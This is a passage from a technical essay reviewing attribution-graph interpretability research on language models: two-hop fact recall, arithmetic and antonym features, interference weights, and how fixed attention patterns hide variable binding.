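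The two graphs have the same layout, but this doesn't show which of two mechanisms the model uses. The model may have one operation, "find the capital of", which it applies to any state, or it may have fifty stored links, such as Texas to Austin and California to Sacramento, each of which gets a boost from "say a capital". Both would produce Sacramento after the swap. The graphs look more like the second, since each state has its own features with their own connections to its capital, and the shared part is "say a capital".

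### Other models and other units

One worry about the Dallas study is that it used a single proprietary model and a single set of learned features. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published a review on Neuronpedia that reported several replications. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features activated first, then "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths again ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

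The review calls attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning that they record what happened on one input rather than describe a general algorithm. A graph can show the steps from Dallas to Austin without directly showing how the model stores facts. The review also reports lookup-like features, each covering particular combinations of inputs, but these come from addition prompts. They are therefore weak evidence about how models recall capitals, although the fifty-links picture above would look much the same.

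In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding replication without transcoders, tracing circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They too held the attention patterns and normalisation constant on each prompt, and they treated each neuron's nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier. But the nodes are the model's own neurons, so there is no learned dictionary that might reorganise the computation and no reconstruction error.

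The researchers wrote 50 questions about state capitals, modeled on the Dallas question. For the Dallas question itself, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons with high attribution scores, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had described in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

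A different model and a different kind of unit produced the same six groups. This is striking, as Arora and colleagues say, but less so given that people who knew the earlier result chose the 23 neurons out of 257. The groups also fit their names only roughly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un". Neurons like these could easily get the model from a Texan city to Texas, but they don't track which Texan city the prompt mentioned.

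Steering the neurons in the "state" group didn't change the answer, even though the word specifies what kind of place connects Dallas to the capital. Perhaps the chosen neurons account for little of what the model does with the word. Or perhaps the word adds little, because "Dallas" and "capital" already point to Austin.

Across all 50 questions, Arora and colleagues tested the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2. In more than half of the examples, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". So when the last step fails, the model often outputs the intermediate fact, which the prompt never stated. That would be hard to explain if the model went straight from Dallas to Austin.

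In *ADAG* (2026), the same four researchers later automated the grouping of neurons. On the Austin prompt, steering a cluster labelled "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, and the beginnings of other answers, such as "Sac", replaced it. Steering more than a dozen other clusters, including "state capital names" and "Oklahoma City Tulsa", left "Austin" above 99%. This confirms that the neurons in the first cluster drive the answer. But that cluster's label includes the city, the relation and the answer, so the result does little to separate the step to Texas from the step to Austin.

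### From one prompt to thousands of swaps

Automation makes it possible to measure how often the intermediate step appears. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 two-hop queries for Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They built the graphs with per-layer transcoders, pruned them to between 40 and 80 nodes, and had GPT-5 mini describe the features and sort them into supernodes. In 97 of the 100 graphs, a supernode represented the correct state or country. The researchers examined the other three by hand and found that two contained suitable features the pipeline had failed to group, while the third pruned graph had none.

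They then tested these supernodes with constrained patching. Switching one off lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling its activation raised that probability, both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. The results on the wrong answers suggest that some of these errors come from an intermediate step that is present but too weak.

So the Texas step is not specific to one prompt. But the 97% figure measures only whether a concept is present. GPT-5 mini identified the intermediate fact in 97 cases from the prompt, the model's top three predictions and a description of each feature. It did not receive information about where a feature was active, which layer it came from or which other features it affected, and Patel and colleagues list this as a limitation. Its input was therefore very close to the unordered list that critics of feature-based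 explanation complain about.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports the largest set of swaps. It also uses Gemma 2 2B, but with a cross-layer transcoder. Its pipeline groups features by how they respond to a few short test prompts. A feature that is active on "is" in one prompt and "the" in another, but always just before the word "capital", goes into a "say capital" group. For the Dallas prompt, the pipeline sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, including Texas, "say Texas" and "say Austin".

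To swap one state for another, they suppressed the groups from the source prompt and amplified the matching groups from the target prompt. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, they let attention respond during the intervention, so the method itself determines less of the outcome. With Texas as the target, the swap produced "Austin" from 40 of the other 49 states. It did so from 38 with groups made by a human annotator, 6 with an equivalent selection of the graph's most influential features, and none with random features. Evidently, for the swap to work, the features must represent the relevant concept as well as influence the output.

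They then tried every ordered pair of states and, without adjusting the pipeline, three other kinds of two-hop question.

| Question | Ordered pairs | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
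| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These numbers show that labelled features have real control over the answer, but they don't measure how often swapping the intermediate fact works. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of three kinds of feature (the city, the state and the capital) and counted the swap as successful if any combination worked. Some combinations include features for the target capital, and amplifying "say Sacramento" twentyfold, the default strength, could make a model say "Sacramento" whether or not it uses California as an intermediate step. The random sets got the same seven chances, so the comparison is fair, but 72.8% is only an upper bound on the success rate for swapping the state alone.

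Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets, probably because Gemma 2 2B often fails to name their capitals. If the model doesn't firmly associate Vermont with Montpelier, using Vermont as the intermediate step won't retrieve the capital. This unevenness again fits stored links of varying strength better than a single operation that works on any state.

### Whether the wiring adds anything

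The reply to the binding objection is that the missing structure is in the connections between features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (ICLR 2026) comes closest to measuring how much can be learned about a computation from the connections that can't be learned from the features alone, although its tasks are boolean logic, arithmetic and school mathematics instead of two-hop facts. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell from an attribution graph whether a step in a model's written reasoning was correct.

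They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders, built a graph for each reasoning step and reduced it to a fixed list of numbers. These came in three families:

- Global statistics, such as the number of active features left after pruning and how uncertain the model was about its output.
- Node statistics, such as the average and maximum activation and influence of the features, and how many were active in each layer.
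- Topological statistics, such as the density of connections and whether some nodes act as hubs.

The main score is AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50%. The best alternative in each row is the strongest of ten methods that use the model's output probabilities or its raw internal activity.

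| Task | Graph classifier | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the simpler methods miss, but a classifier trained on one task does poorly on others. One trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best alternative there, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.8% on boolean expressions, slightly worse than guessing.

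Zhao and colleagues also removed each family in turn on the arithmetic task. The topological statistics, which describe connection structure, helped, but less than the other two families. The score fell from 92.5% to 90.9% without them, to 89.6% without the global statistics, and to 88.3% without the node statistics. At a setting that catches 95% of the errors, the share of correct steps flagged by mistake rose from 37.1% to 39.2% without the topological statistics and to 49.1% without the node statistics.

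This comparison can somewhat understate the contribution of the connections, because the node statistics include influence, which is calculated from the edges. Removing one family also shows only the contribution that the other two can't replace.

The more serious limitation for studying binding is that the classifier gets no information about what any feature represents. Its inputs include how many features are active and how densely they connect, but not that an arrow runs from Bob to "say Bob" and none from Alice. If two graphs differed only in that Alice and Bob were swapped, all the statistics could be the same. So although the classifier succeeded, neither success nor failure could show whether graphs capture who did what to whom.

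One of their interventions comes closer to testing binding, because it uses an expression, 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), in which the two 7s play different roles. The model correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding the 7 inside the brackets. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set the feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. But that feature doesn't specify which 7 belongs inside the brackets, and the intervention didn't identify what in the model keeps track of that.

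### One city and one state

The evidence for an intermediate step is strong. It comes from transcoder features and raw neurons, three models, and well over a hundred prompts. The swaps also reasonably meet the requirement that an explanation work for new fillers. When California replaces Texas, the rest of the computation proceeds as if California had been the original intermediate step.

None of this requires the model to bind anything, since an unordered list of "Dallas", "state" and "capital" is enough to reach "Austin".

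Suppose a toy model only adds up votes. Texas features give two votes to every Texan city, California features give two votes to every Californian city, and "say a capital" features give two votes to every capital. This model cannot represent which item goes with which. Reversing a group of features, as the inhibition experiments do, makes its votes negative.

| Change | Austin | Houston | Sacramento | Oakland |
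|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Texas and "say a capital" active) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reverse Texas | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reverse "say a capital" | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Reverse Texas and add California | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Keep Texas and add California | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The first four rows reproduce the pattern of answers Lindsey and colleagues found. The toy model outputs Austin on the original prompt, another state's capital when Texas is reversed, a city that isn't a capital when "say a capital" is reversed, and Sacramento after the swap. It also has a real intermediate step, since it gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas. Haiku is certainly more complicated than the toy model, but the experiments don't distinguish it from a model that can't bind.

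Such a model fails on the last row. In the prompt "Alice lives in Dallas. Bob lives in Oakland. The capital of the state where Bob lives is", both states are active, and the votes for Austin and Sacramento tie. To answer correctly, the model has to use the fact that Bob is paired with Oakland. A useful graph would have to show why California, rather than Texas, determines the answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list how models do this "variable binding" among the open questions about model mechanisms.

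The swap experiment can be seen as a limited test of binding, since "the state containing Dallas" is a role that Texas fills, and the experimenters changed the filler while leaving the rest in place. It is limited because the prompt involves only one state, so there is no competing role that Texas could fill. Exchanging the roles of Dallas and Texas doesn't help, because "the capital of the state containing Texas" isn't a sensible question.

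The argument works for the Dallas prompt because "capital of" and "state containing" fit together in only one order, but some chains can run in two. The mother of Elizabeth II's father was Mary of Teck, while the father of her mother was Claude Bowes-Lyon. Both questions contain one named person and the same two relations, so they look identical as unordered lists, and a model that adds up votes would give the same answer to both. Graphs for these two prompts could show whether the model applies the relations in the right order, which the Dallas graph can't. In the first graph, "father" should act on Elizabeth and "mother" on the result, and in the second the order should be reversed. The two-hop datasets above contain no such pairs. They ask about capitals, authors, founders and painters, where the order of the steps is never in doubt.

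## How relations appear among features

The capital-city questions never required a model to keep track of how two things in the prompt were related. Sums, opposites, acronyms and comparisons come closer to requiring this, because the answer depends on applying some relation to the items given. Something in the model has to apply "plus", "opposite of" or "later than", and an attribution graph should show what it is. It might be a feature of its own, a large collection of features for particular combinations, such as 6 with 9, or only a pattern in the graph's arrows, with no matching node.

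### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature does, they ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted the feature's activity at the equals sign against the two numbers. A feature that responds to one particular sum shows up as a diagonal line, and a feature that responds to final digits shows up as a grid. Within this set of problems, the plots describe a feature completely. In most graph studies, researchers have to guess a feature's meaning from texts that activate it, and they can easily guess wrong. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues had thought that a feature for "6 plus 9" was a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

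The graph contains two parallel pathways. In the ones-digit pathway, features for the final digits 6 and 9 activate a lookup feature, "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. This feature activates others for sums that end in 5. In the magnitude pathway, a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". The model needs both pathways to reach 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

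The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Suppressing the final digit of either number suppressed the whole ones-digit pathway and left the magnitude pathway mostly intact. Suppressing the rough sizes of the numbers did the opposite. When they suppressed the 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits. The finding that the model works out the final digit separately from the rough size of the sum is better supported.

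The relation between 6 and 9 appears as a single feature, one entry in a memorised addition table. The model also uses this entry far outside arithmetic prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998. Such features can also supply intermediate results. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", but they also activate later features that lead to 27 when other features indicate that a multiplication follows.

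Adding two numbers doesn't require binding, though. Even exchanging their final digits leaves the sum unchanged, because 39 + 56 is also 95. The model can therefore split each number into a final digit and a rough size without tracking which digit belongs with which size. The citation is harder because the model has to pick the volume number and the founding year out of a page full of numbers and bring them together. The lookup feature then adds them. Lindsey and colleagues leave it to future work to explain how the model recognises what to add.

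### What one additive feature cannot do

It may seem odd that the model needs lookup features when it could add the numbers directly. Ameisen and colleagues explain them by the parallelogram constraint, which follows from the way features add up their inputs. Suppose that, with attention held constant, an item x in one place contributes g(x) and an item y in another contributes h(y). The feature's pre-activation is then

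p(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) + c,

where c is a constant. For any two pairs (x, y) and (z, w), the same four contributions appear on both sides of

p(x, y) + p(z, w) = p(x, w) + p(z, y).

If the feature is active on both (x, y) and (z, w), each term on the left exceeds the threshold θ, so their total exceeds 2θ. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must exceed θ, which means the feature is also active on (x, w) or (z, y).

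For example, a feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but it would then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6. A model can avoid this mistake by first using features for single pairs, such as 1 + 4, which the constraint allows, and then a later feature that is active whenever any pair that makes 5 is present.

The constraint applies to "_6 + _9" itself, which responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order. If the feature computed this in one additive step, being active on both (6, 9) and (9, 6) would make it active on at least one of (6, 6) and (9, 9) as well. So if it is as selective as its label suggests, earlier features must already have performed part of the computation.

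### From numbers to roles

Ameisen and colleagues apply the constraint only to arithmetic, so extending it to roles goes beyond their paper. But the proof doesn't require x and y to be numbers, so it also shows that one additive feature can't pick out exactly the couples Alice–Bob and Carol–Dave.

Pair-specific features, such as one for "Alice loves Bob", avoid this problem, but the model may need one for every ordered pair. If any of 100 people can fill either role, that is 100 × 100 = 10,000 features. Role-specific features, such as "Alice as lover", would number only 200, but they can't show who loves whom when there are two couples. The same four features would be active whether Alice loves Bob and Carol loves Dave, or Alice loves Dave and Carol loves Bob.

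A large model might have room for 10,000 features, but at one feature per ordered pair of people, that covers only one relation among 100 people. The same relation among 10,000 people would require up to 100 million. A model that relied on these features would also have none for a name it had never seen in that relation.

Addition also has 100 possibilities in each of two places, and so 10,000 combinations, but Haiku can avoid listing them all. Suppose a model sorted the numbers into 20 bands of five, and used one lookup feature for each of the 400 pairs of bands and one for each of the 100 pairs of final digits. The pair of bands narrows the sum to nine consecutive numbers, and the final digits determine which one it is. The model then needs 500 lookup features instead of 10,000. Haiku's features are less tidy than this, but they reduce the number needed in the same way. This doesn't work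 for names, because no part of the name "Alice" helps to determine whom she loves.

Using several layers can help in a different way. Suppose a model reads "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves Dave" and has to say whom Alice loves. Imagine that attention has already copied all the names to the final position, in a form that keeps the sentences and roles apart. The model could then proceed as follows:

1. One hundred features, one per name, check whether the person in the question is also the lover in the first sentence.
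2. A single feature becomes active if any of them is active, whoever the person is.
3. One hundred more features each require that single feature together with one particular name as the loved person in the first sentence, and push the model to say that name.

The two sentences together need 402 features, none of which represents a pair such as Alice and Bob. The middle feature would be especially valuable in an attribution graph. It would mean "the question is about the first sentence" and would be equally active for Alice, Carol or anyone else. A trained model may not work this way, but this construction gives researchers something specific to look for.

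Attention can do the matching even more efficiently, since it multiplies information from two positions instead of adding it. *Indirect object identification* is a standard task that requires such matching. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a single layer with two attention heads, no MLPs and no normalisation solved a symbolic version of the task perfectly. A model with two layers and one head did about as well, mainly because the first layer influenced where the second attended. These are tiny models trained for one task. Still, transcoder features stand in for MLPs, so an ordinary attribution graph of such a model would contain no features. It would have an arrow from "Mary" to the answer but wouldn't show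 why the model didn't choose "John".

### Opposites in three languages

In the study of opposites, the relation has its own features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They describe the computation as an operation (opposite), an operand (small) and a language. The core features were mostly the same in all three languages. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on every prompt, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs.

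The antonym features are active in the middle layers at the final token, just before the model names an opposite. To test them, the researchers took synonym features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". In each language, they suppressed the antonym features and activated the synonym features in their place. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, and the "say large" features weakened. The experiment needed unnaturally strong activation, six times the synonym features' level on their original prompt. But the answer changed at about four times the original level in every language, which suggests that all three prompts rely on the same mechanism.

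The researchers also edited the operand, replacing the size features on the word "small" with heat features from the word "hot". The model then gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. This is good evidence that the relation is general, because the same operation works on a new word. The individual opposites are presumably still stored one by one, since no rule leads from "small" to "big". The antonym features seem to select which kind of stored link the model uses.

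A defender of the binding objection could fairly say that this only adds another item to the list. Anyone who knows that "opposite" and "small" are active can answer "big", because there is only one operation and one word to apply it to. A harder prompt would ask for the opposite of "small" and a synonym of "hot". Swapping the two operations would leave the list of concepts the same but change the answers from "big" and "warm" to something like "tiny" and "cold". A graph that explained both answers would have to show which operation acts on which word.

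The present graphs probably couldn't do so, because even the simple prompt's graph has a gap. The antonym features seem to influence the "large" features by changing where attention heads attend, which the method can't trace. Lindsey and colleagues draw this step as a dotted line and describe it as a kind of counterexample to their approach. So the graph has nodes for the relation and for the word it applies to, but no ordinary arrow showing the relation being applied to the word.

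### Putting the letters of an acronym in order

An acronym, unlike a sum, depends on the order of its parts. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" could form GAD as well as DAG, so an unordered list of them isn't enough to determine which is right. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the research model 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

In the graph, each word activates features that promote its first letter in the correct place. For example, "Analytics" contributes to "say _A", which leads to "say DA_" and then "say DAG". The letter is the filler and its place in the acronym is the role, so these features resemble the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted. Covering 26 letters in three places takes only 78 such features, whereas a separate feature for every three-letter string would take 17,576. But the graph also contains features for longer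 combinations, including one for the whole answer.

Interventions broadly confirmed these paths. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group. The combination therefore depends on both words, but these results don't show that the model would reorder the letters if the words were reordered. "DAG" is a single token and a familiar abbreviation in computing, so a model that had collected the letters D, A and G without their order might still prefer it to the alternatives. A title such as "The National Analytics Digital Group", which calls for ADG, would be a better test. If the model tracks word order, the features for both words should then connect to letter features for different positions than they did for DAG.

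The graph shows that attention carries information from "Analytics" to the features for the second letter, but not why attention links that word to that position. "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it may matter mainly through its effect on attention patterns.

Of the four cases, the acronym comes closest to a binding problem. It would pass the role-swap check, at least for letters and their positions, if reordering the words in the title reordered the arrows to match.

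### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

The greater-than task is useful because researchers had already worked out much of its mechanism by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

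A model can favor end years later than the starting year without any feature that means "greater than". It could have one feature for each year k that is active whenever the starting year is k or later and subtracts one point from the score of every end year up to and including k. If the starting year is 3, the features for 1, 2 and 3 are active, so end year 1 loses three points, end year 2 loses two, end year 3 loses one, and later years lose none. A hundred such features handle all 10,000 combinations of start and end years. The relation exists only in how the features differ from one another, so a graph for a single starting year would not show it, and one would have to compare graphs for many starting years.

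*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for the mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire trained the transcoder with 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 were active on each token. Its token accuracy was 59%, which the company describes as consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. The researchers built one graph, for the prompt about 1711, and chose the features that contributed most to the top ten outputs. They then varied the starting year and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible end year.

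| Feature | Starting years for which it contributes | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Little dependence on the starting year | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 407684 | Little dependence on the starting year | Above about 15 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Under 27 | Small numbers |
| 399423 | Odd numbers | Even numbers |

Some of the most influential features promote late years more or less regardless of when the war began. For example, feature 425104 would promote 62 even if the starting year were 90. Others apply so narrowly that Goodfire compares them to special-case lookups. One influential feature promotes small numbers, which seems to be the opposite of what this task requires. The neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found depend much more clearly on the starting year.

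The prompt probably explains part of the difference. When a war starts in 1711, 88 of the 100 possible endings come later, so a preference for large numbers is nearly always right. Choosing features by their influence on this prompt will therefore tend to find ones that don't depend on the starting year. A prompt about 1790 would leave only nine later years and should select different features. Goodfire lists the reliance on one prompt as a limitation and suggests combining several.

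The calculated effects of many features disagreed with the texts that activate them most, which is another reason not to conclude that the model lacks a proper comparison. For example, feature 425104 tends to be active just before the largest year in a passage, which would require some sensitivity to the other years there. The calculation considers each feature in isolation, so it may miss what the features do together. This is a serious gap if the relation lies in how they work together, as in the scheme above.

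The last feature in the table promotes even numbers after odd ones, but in ordinary text it responds most strongly between the halves of contrasting pairs, such as at the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general representation of opposition, which would make it similar to Haiku's antonym features. However, a set of calculated effects and some example texts are weak evidence for such an abstract interpretation.

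### One relation or many special cases

The model appears to use a table of cases for addition, a general operation for opposites, and something in between for greater-than. But these impressions come from a transcoder's learned features, which may not divide up the computation the way the model does.

One problem is feature splitting, where a dictionary contains many narrow features instead of one broad one. The twelve "during" prompts mentioned earlier are the clearest example. Ameisen and colleagues found that such features became less general as the transcoder grew. A related problem is feature absorption, where narrow features take over cases that a broad one should cover. This can leave, for example, a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Smaller transcoders may have broader features, but they capture less of the model's computation.

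If twelve uses of one ordinary word share no output feature, then finding different features for "Alice loves Bob" and "Carol loves Dave" would be weak evidence that the model uses different operations for them. The transcoder might be splitting a single operation by context. Interventions are more informative than comparing feature lists. The synonym features taken from an English prompt changed the answers in French and Chinese, which is hard to explain if each language had its own operation. The same test could be run on "loves" by activating features from a prompt about one couple in a prompt about another.

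### Weights that hold for every prompt

Comparing graphs one prompt at a time is slow, so it would help to read a relation directly from weights that stay the same on every prompt. Virtual weights, introduced earlier, make this possible for features at the same position. Each is the inner product of what the source feature s writes before the target's layer with the direction that the target t detects:

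V(s→t) = ⟨Σℓ dₛ(ℓ), eₜ⟩.

This approach worked well for addition. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Features that promote outputs ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other pairs whose sums end in 5. The addition table is therefore more structured than a set of unrelated facts, because different pairs with the same result lead to the same outputs. On this evidence, the model represents addition as a list of digit pairs, which it applies to numbers of all sizes.

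Arithmetic is an unusually favourable domain. When Ameisen and colleagues examined a "say a game name" feature in 18L, many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which they present as preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) attribute such connections to interference between features and regard them as little more than noise. They say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these interference weights.

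The proposed correction uses data on which features are active together. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the virtual weight by a measure of co-activation:

TWERA(s→t) = (E[aₜ aₛ] / E[aₜ]) × V(s→t).

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, and E is the average over a large body of text. Suppose the target is active on ten tokens, always at strength 1, and the source is active at strength 1 on eight of them. The virtual weight is then multiplied by 0.8. If the source is never active when the target is, the result is zero, however large the virtual weight. Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA made them much easier to interpret.

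But the correction gave many extremely small virtual weights high scores, so co-activation sometimes affects the score more than the connection itself does. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time as the other. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation, which makes them less reliable as a description of the weights.

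Relying on co-activation creates a further difficulty for binding. A general relation should work for combinations that are new to the model, but these have little or no co-activation in the data. If a model could link Alice to Bob but the two rarely appeared together, the link would get a low TWERA score. TWERA might therefore make a general ability look like a list of familiar cases. Like the virtual weights it corrects, TWERA also leaves out connections between positions.

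The size of a weight does not seem to be an easy way to tell whether it is useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* breaks a one-layer transformer into about 331 million virtual weights, estimates how individual weights affect its predictions, and finds helpful and harmful ones at every size. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows it in the training data. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output worsened the model's loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), and removing 85% worsened it by 0.1. But the helpful weights that remained outnumbered the original model's 2.9 million parameters. Removing interference may therefore leave far too many weights to read as a set of general relations.

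Some researchers are more optimistic about other kinds of model. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reads connections between concepts in vision transformers directly from the weights of cross-layer transcoders. This avoids computing and combining graphs for thousands of images. Interference is still a concern, since it isn't specific to language.

### Analogies

An analogy would be a particularly good test because the prompt doesn't name the relation. To complete "Paris is to France as Berlin is to", a model has to work out how Paris is related to France and apply that relation to Berlin. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) describes these two steps as the core of such problems. As of October 2026, however, no peer-reviewed study seems to have used attribution graphs to study analogies.

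A self-published report, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* (2026), is at most a starting point for further research. It lists 180 features that appear in the graphs of five analogies, including one automatically labeled "analogies". All five prompts follow the pattern "X is to Y as Z is to", so the shared features may simply respond to that pattern. A useful control would keep the wording but break the relation, as in "Paris is to France as Tuesday is to". Features that remained equally active would be poor candidates for representing the relation.

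Analogies may also require an ability that the two-hop questions don't test. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares analogical reasoning with chaining facts together while removing a growing share of the basic facts that connect entities. Chaining remained reliable even when many facts were missing, but analogical reasoning deteriorated and eventually failed to emerge. A model could therefore get from Dallas to Austin by chaining facts without being able to apply a relation from one pair to another.

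## What fixed attention patterns hide about binding

The graph for opposites had a gap where the antonym features seemed to redirect attention. Such gaps are likely to matter more on prompts that require binding, because the model's choice between Alice's city and Bob's city depends largely on which tokens it attends to.

To decide where to look, a head computes a query vector q at the current position i and a key vector k at every position j up to that point. It turns their inner products into scores, and the scores into attention weights that sum to 1:

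s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

α(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₘ exp s(i, m),

where d is the number of entries in each query or key and m runs over the same positions as j. Because an attribution graph holds α constant, the scores that set it appear nowhere in the graph. A feature that matters only because it raises or lowers a score has no path to the output at all, so pruning will remove it.

Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on case studies in which attention wasn't central to the computation. They also found many cases where treating attention patterns as fixed made their graphs "essentially useless". This selection is a particular problem for studying binding, because the prompts they avoided are probably the ones where the model has to keep one pair distinct from another.

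### Aunt Sally and the end of the war

Ameisen and colleagues document two of these failures. In the first, the prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows with "Sally". Researchers understand this behavior in much smaller models, where an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" because the word before "Sally" matches the current word. But Haiku's graph only has edges from features for the word "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output. It shows that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but leaves out the role of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could count as a step backwards, since older methods could explain the match.

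This prompt doesn't strictly require binding, because it contains only one name to choose. Binding is required in their second failure, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The choices are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". The model's weights can store the fact that the war ended in 1945, but only the prompt pairs 1945 with the letter B.

The main path in the graph runs from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct answer, through "say B" features to the output. A second path runs directly from the token "B". The first feature ties the letter to a place in the text, but the graph doesn't connect that place to the question about the war or show why the model took its answer from there instead of from the words of option A.

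Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They conjecture that such features help attention find the right option, but stress that much of the mechanism remains unclear. If the conjecture is right, the features would be similar to the middle feature in the construction for Alice and Carol above, because they would mark one option as the relevant one, whatever its letter or content.

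Ameisen and colleagues also mention an alternative, especially for the direct path from "B". The model might attach a shared identifier to "B", "1945" and the tokens near them, and use it to attend straight back to the letter. The two accounts differ in what the model matches and where it finds the letter. We can't tell from the graph which is right, because in both accounts the decisive step happens in the attention scores.

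### Alice in Paris, Bob in Rome

A constructed example makes the gap easier to see. Suppose a toy model reads "Alice is in Paris. Bob is in Rome. Bob is in" and a single attention head finds the answer. A Paris feature and a Rome feature are each active at 2.0 on their own words. The head's OV circuit turns one unit of either feature into 2.5 points for that city in the output. From the last position, the head gives a weight of 0.9 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "Paris". The two edges are

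Rome feature → output "Rome": 2.0 × 0.9 × 2.5 = 4.5

Paris feature → output "Paris": 2.0 × 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.5.

The model therefore answers "Rome". If we change the last name to Alice, the attention weights switch and so do the edges.

| Last name | Attention to "Paris" | Attention to "Rome" | Edge to "Paris" | Edge to "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

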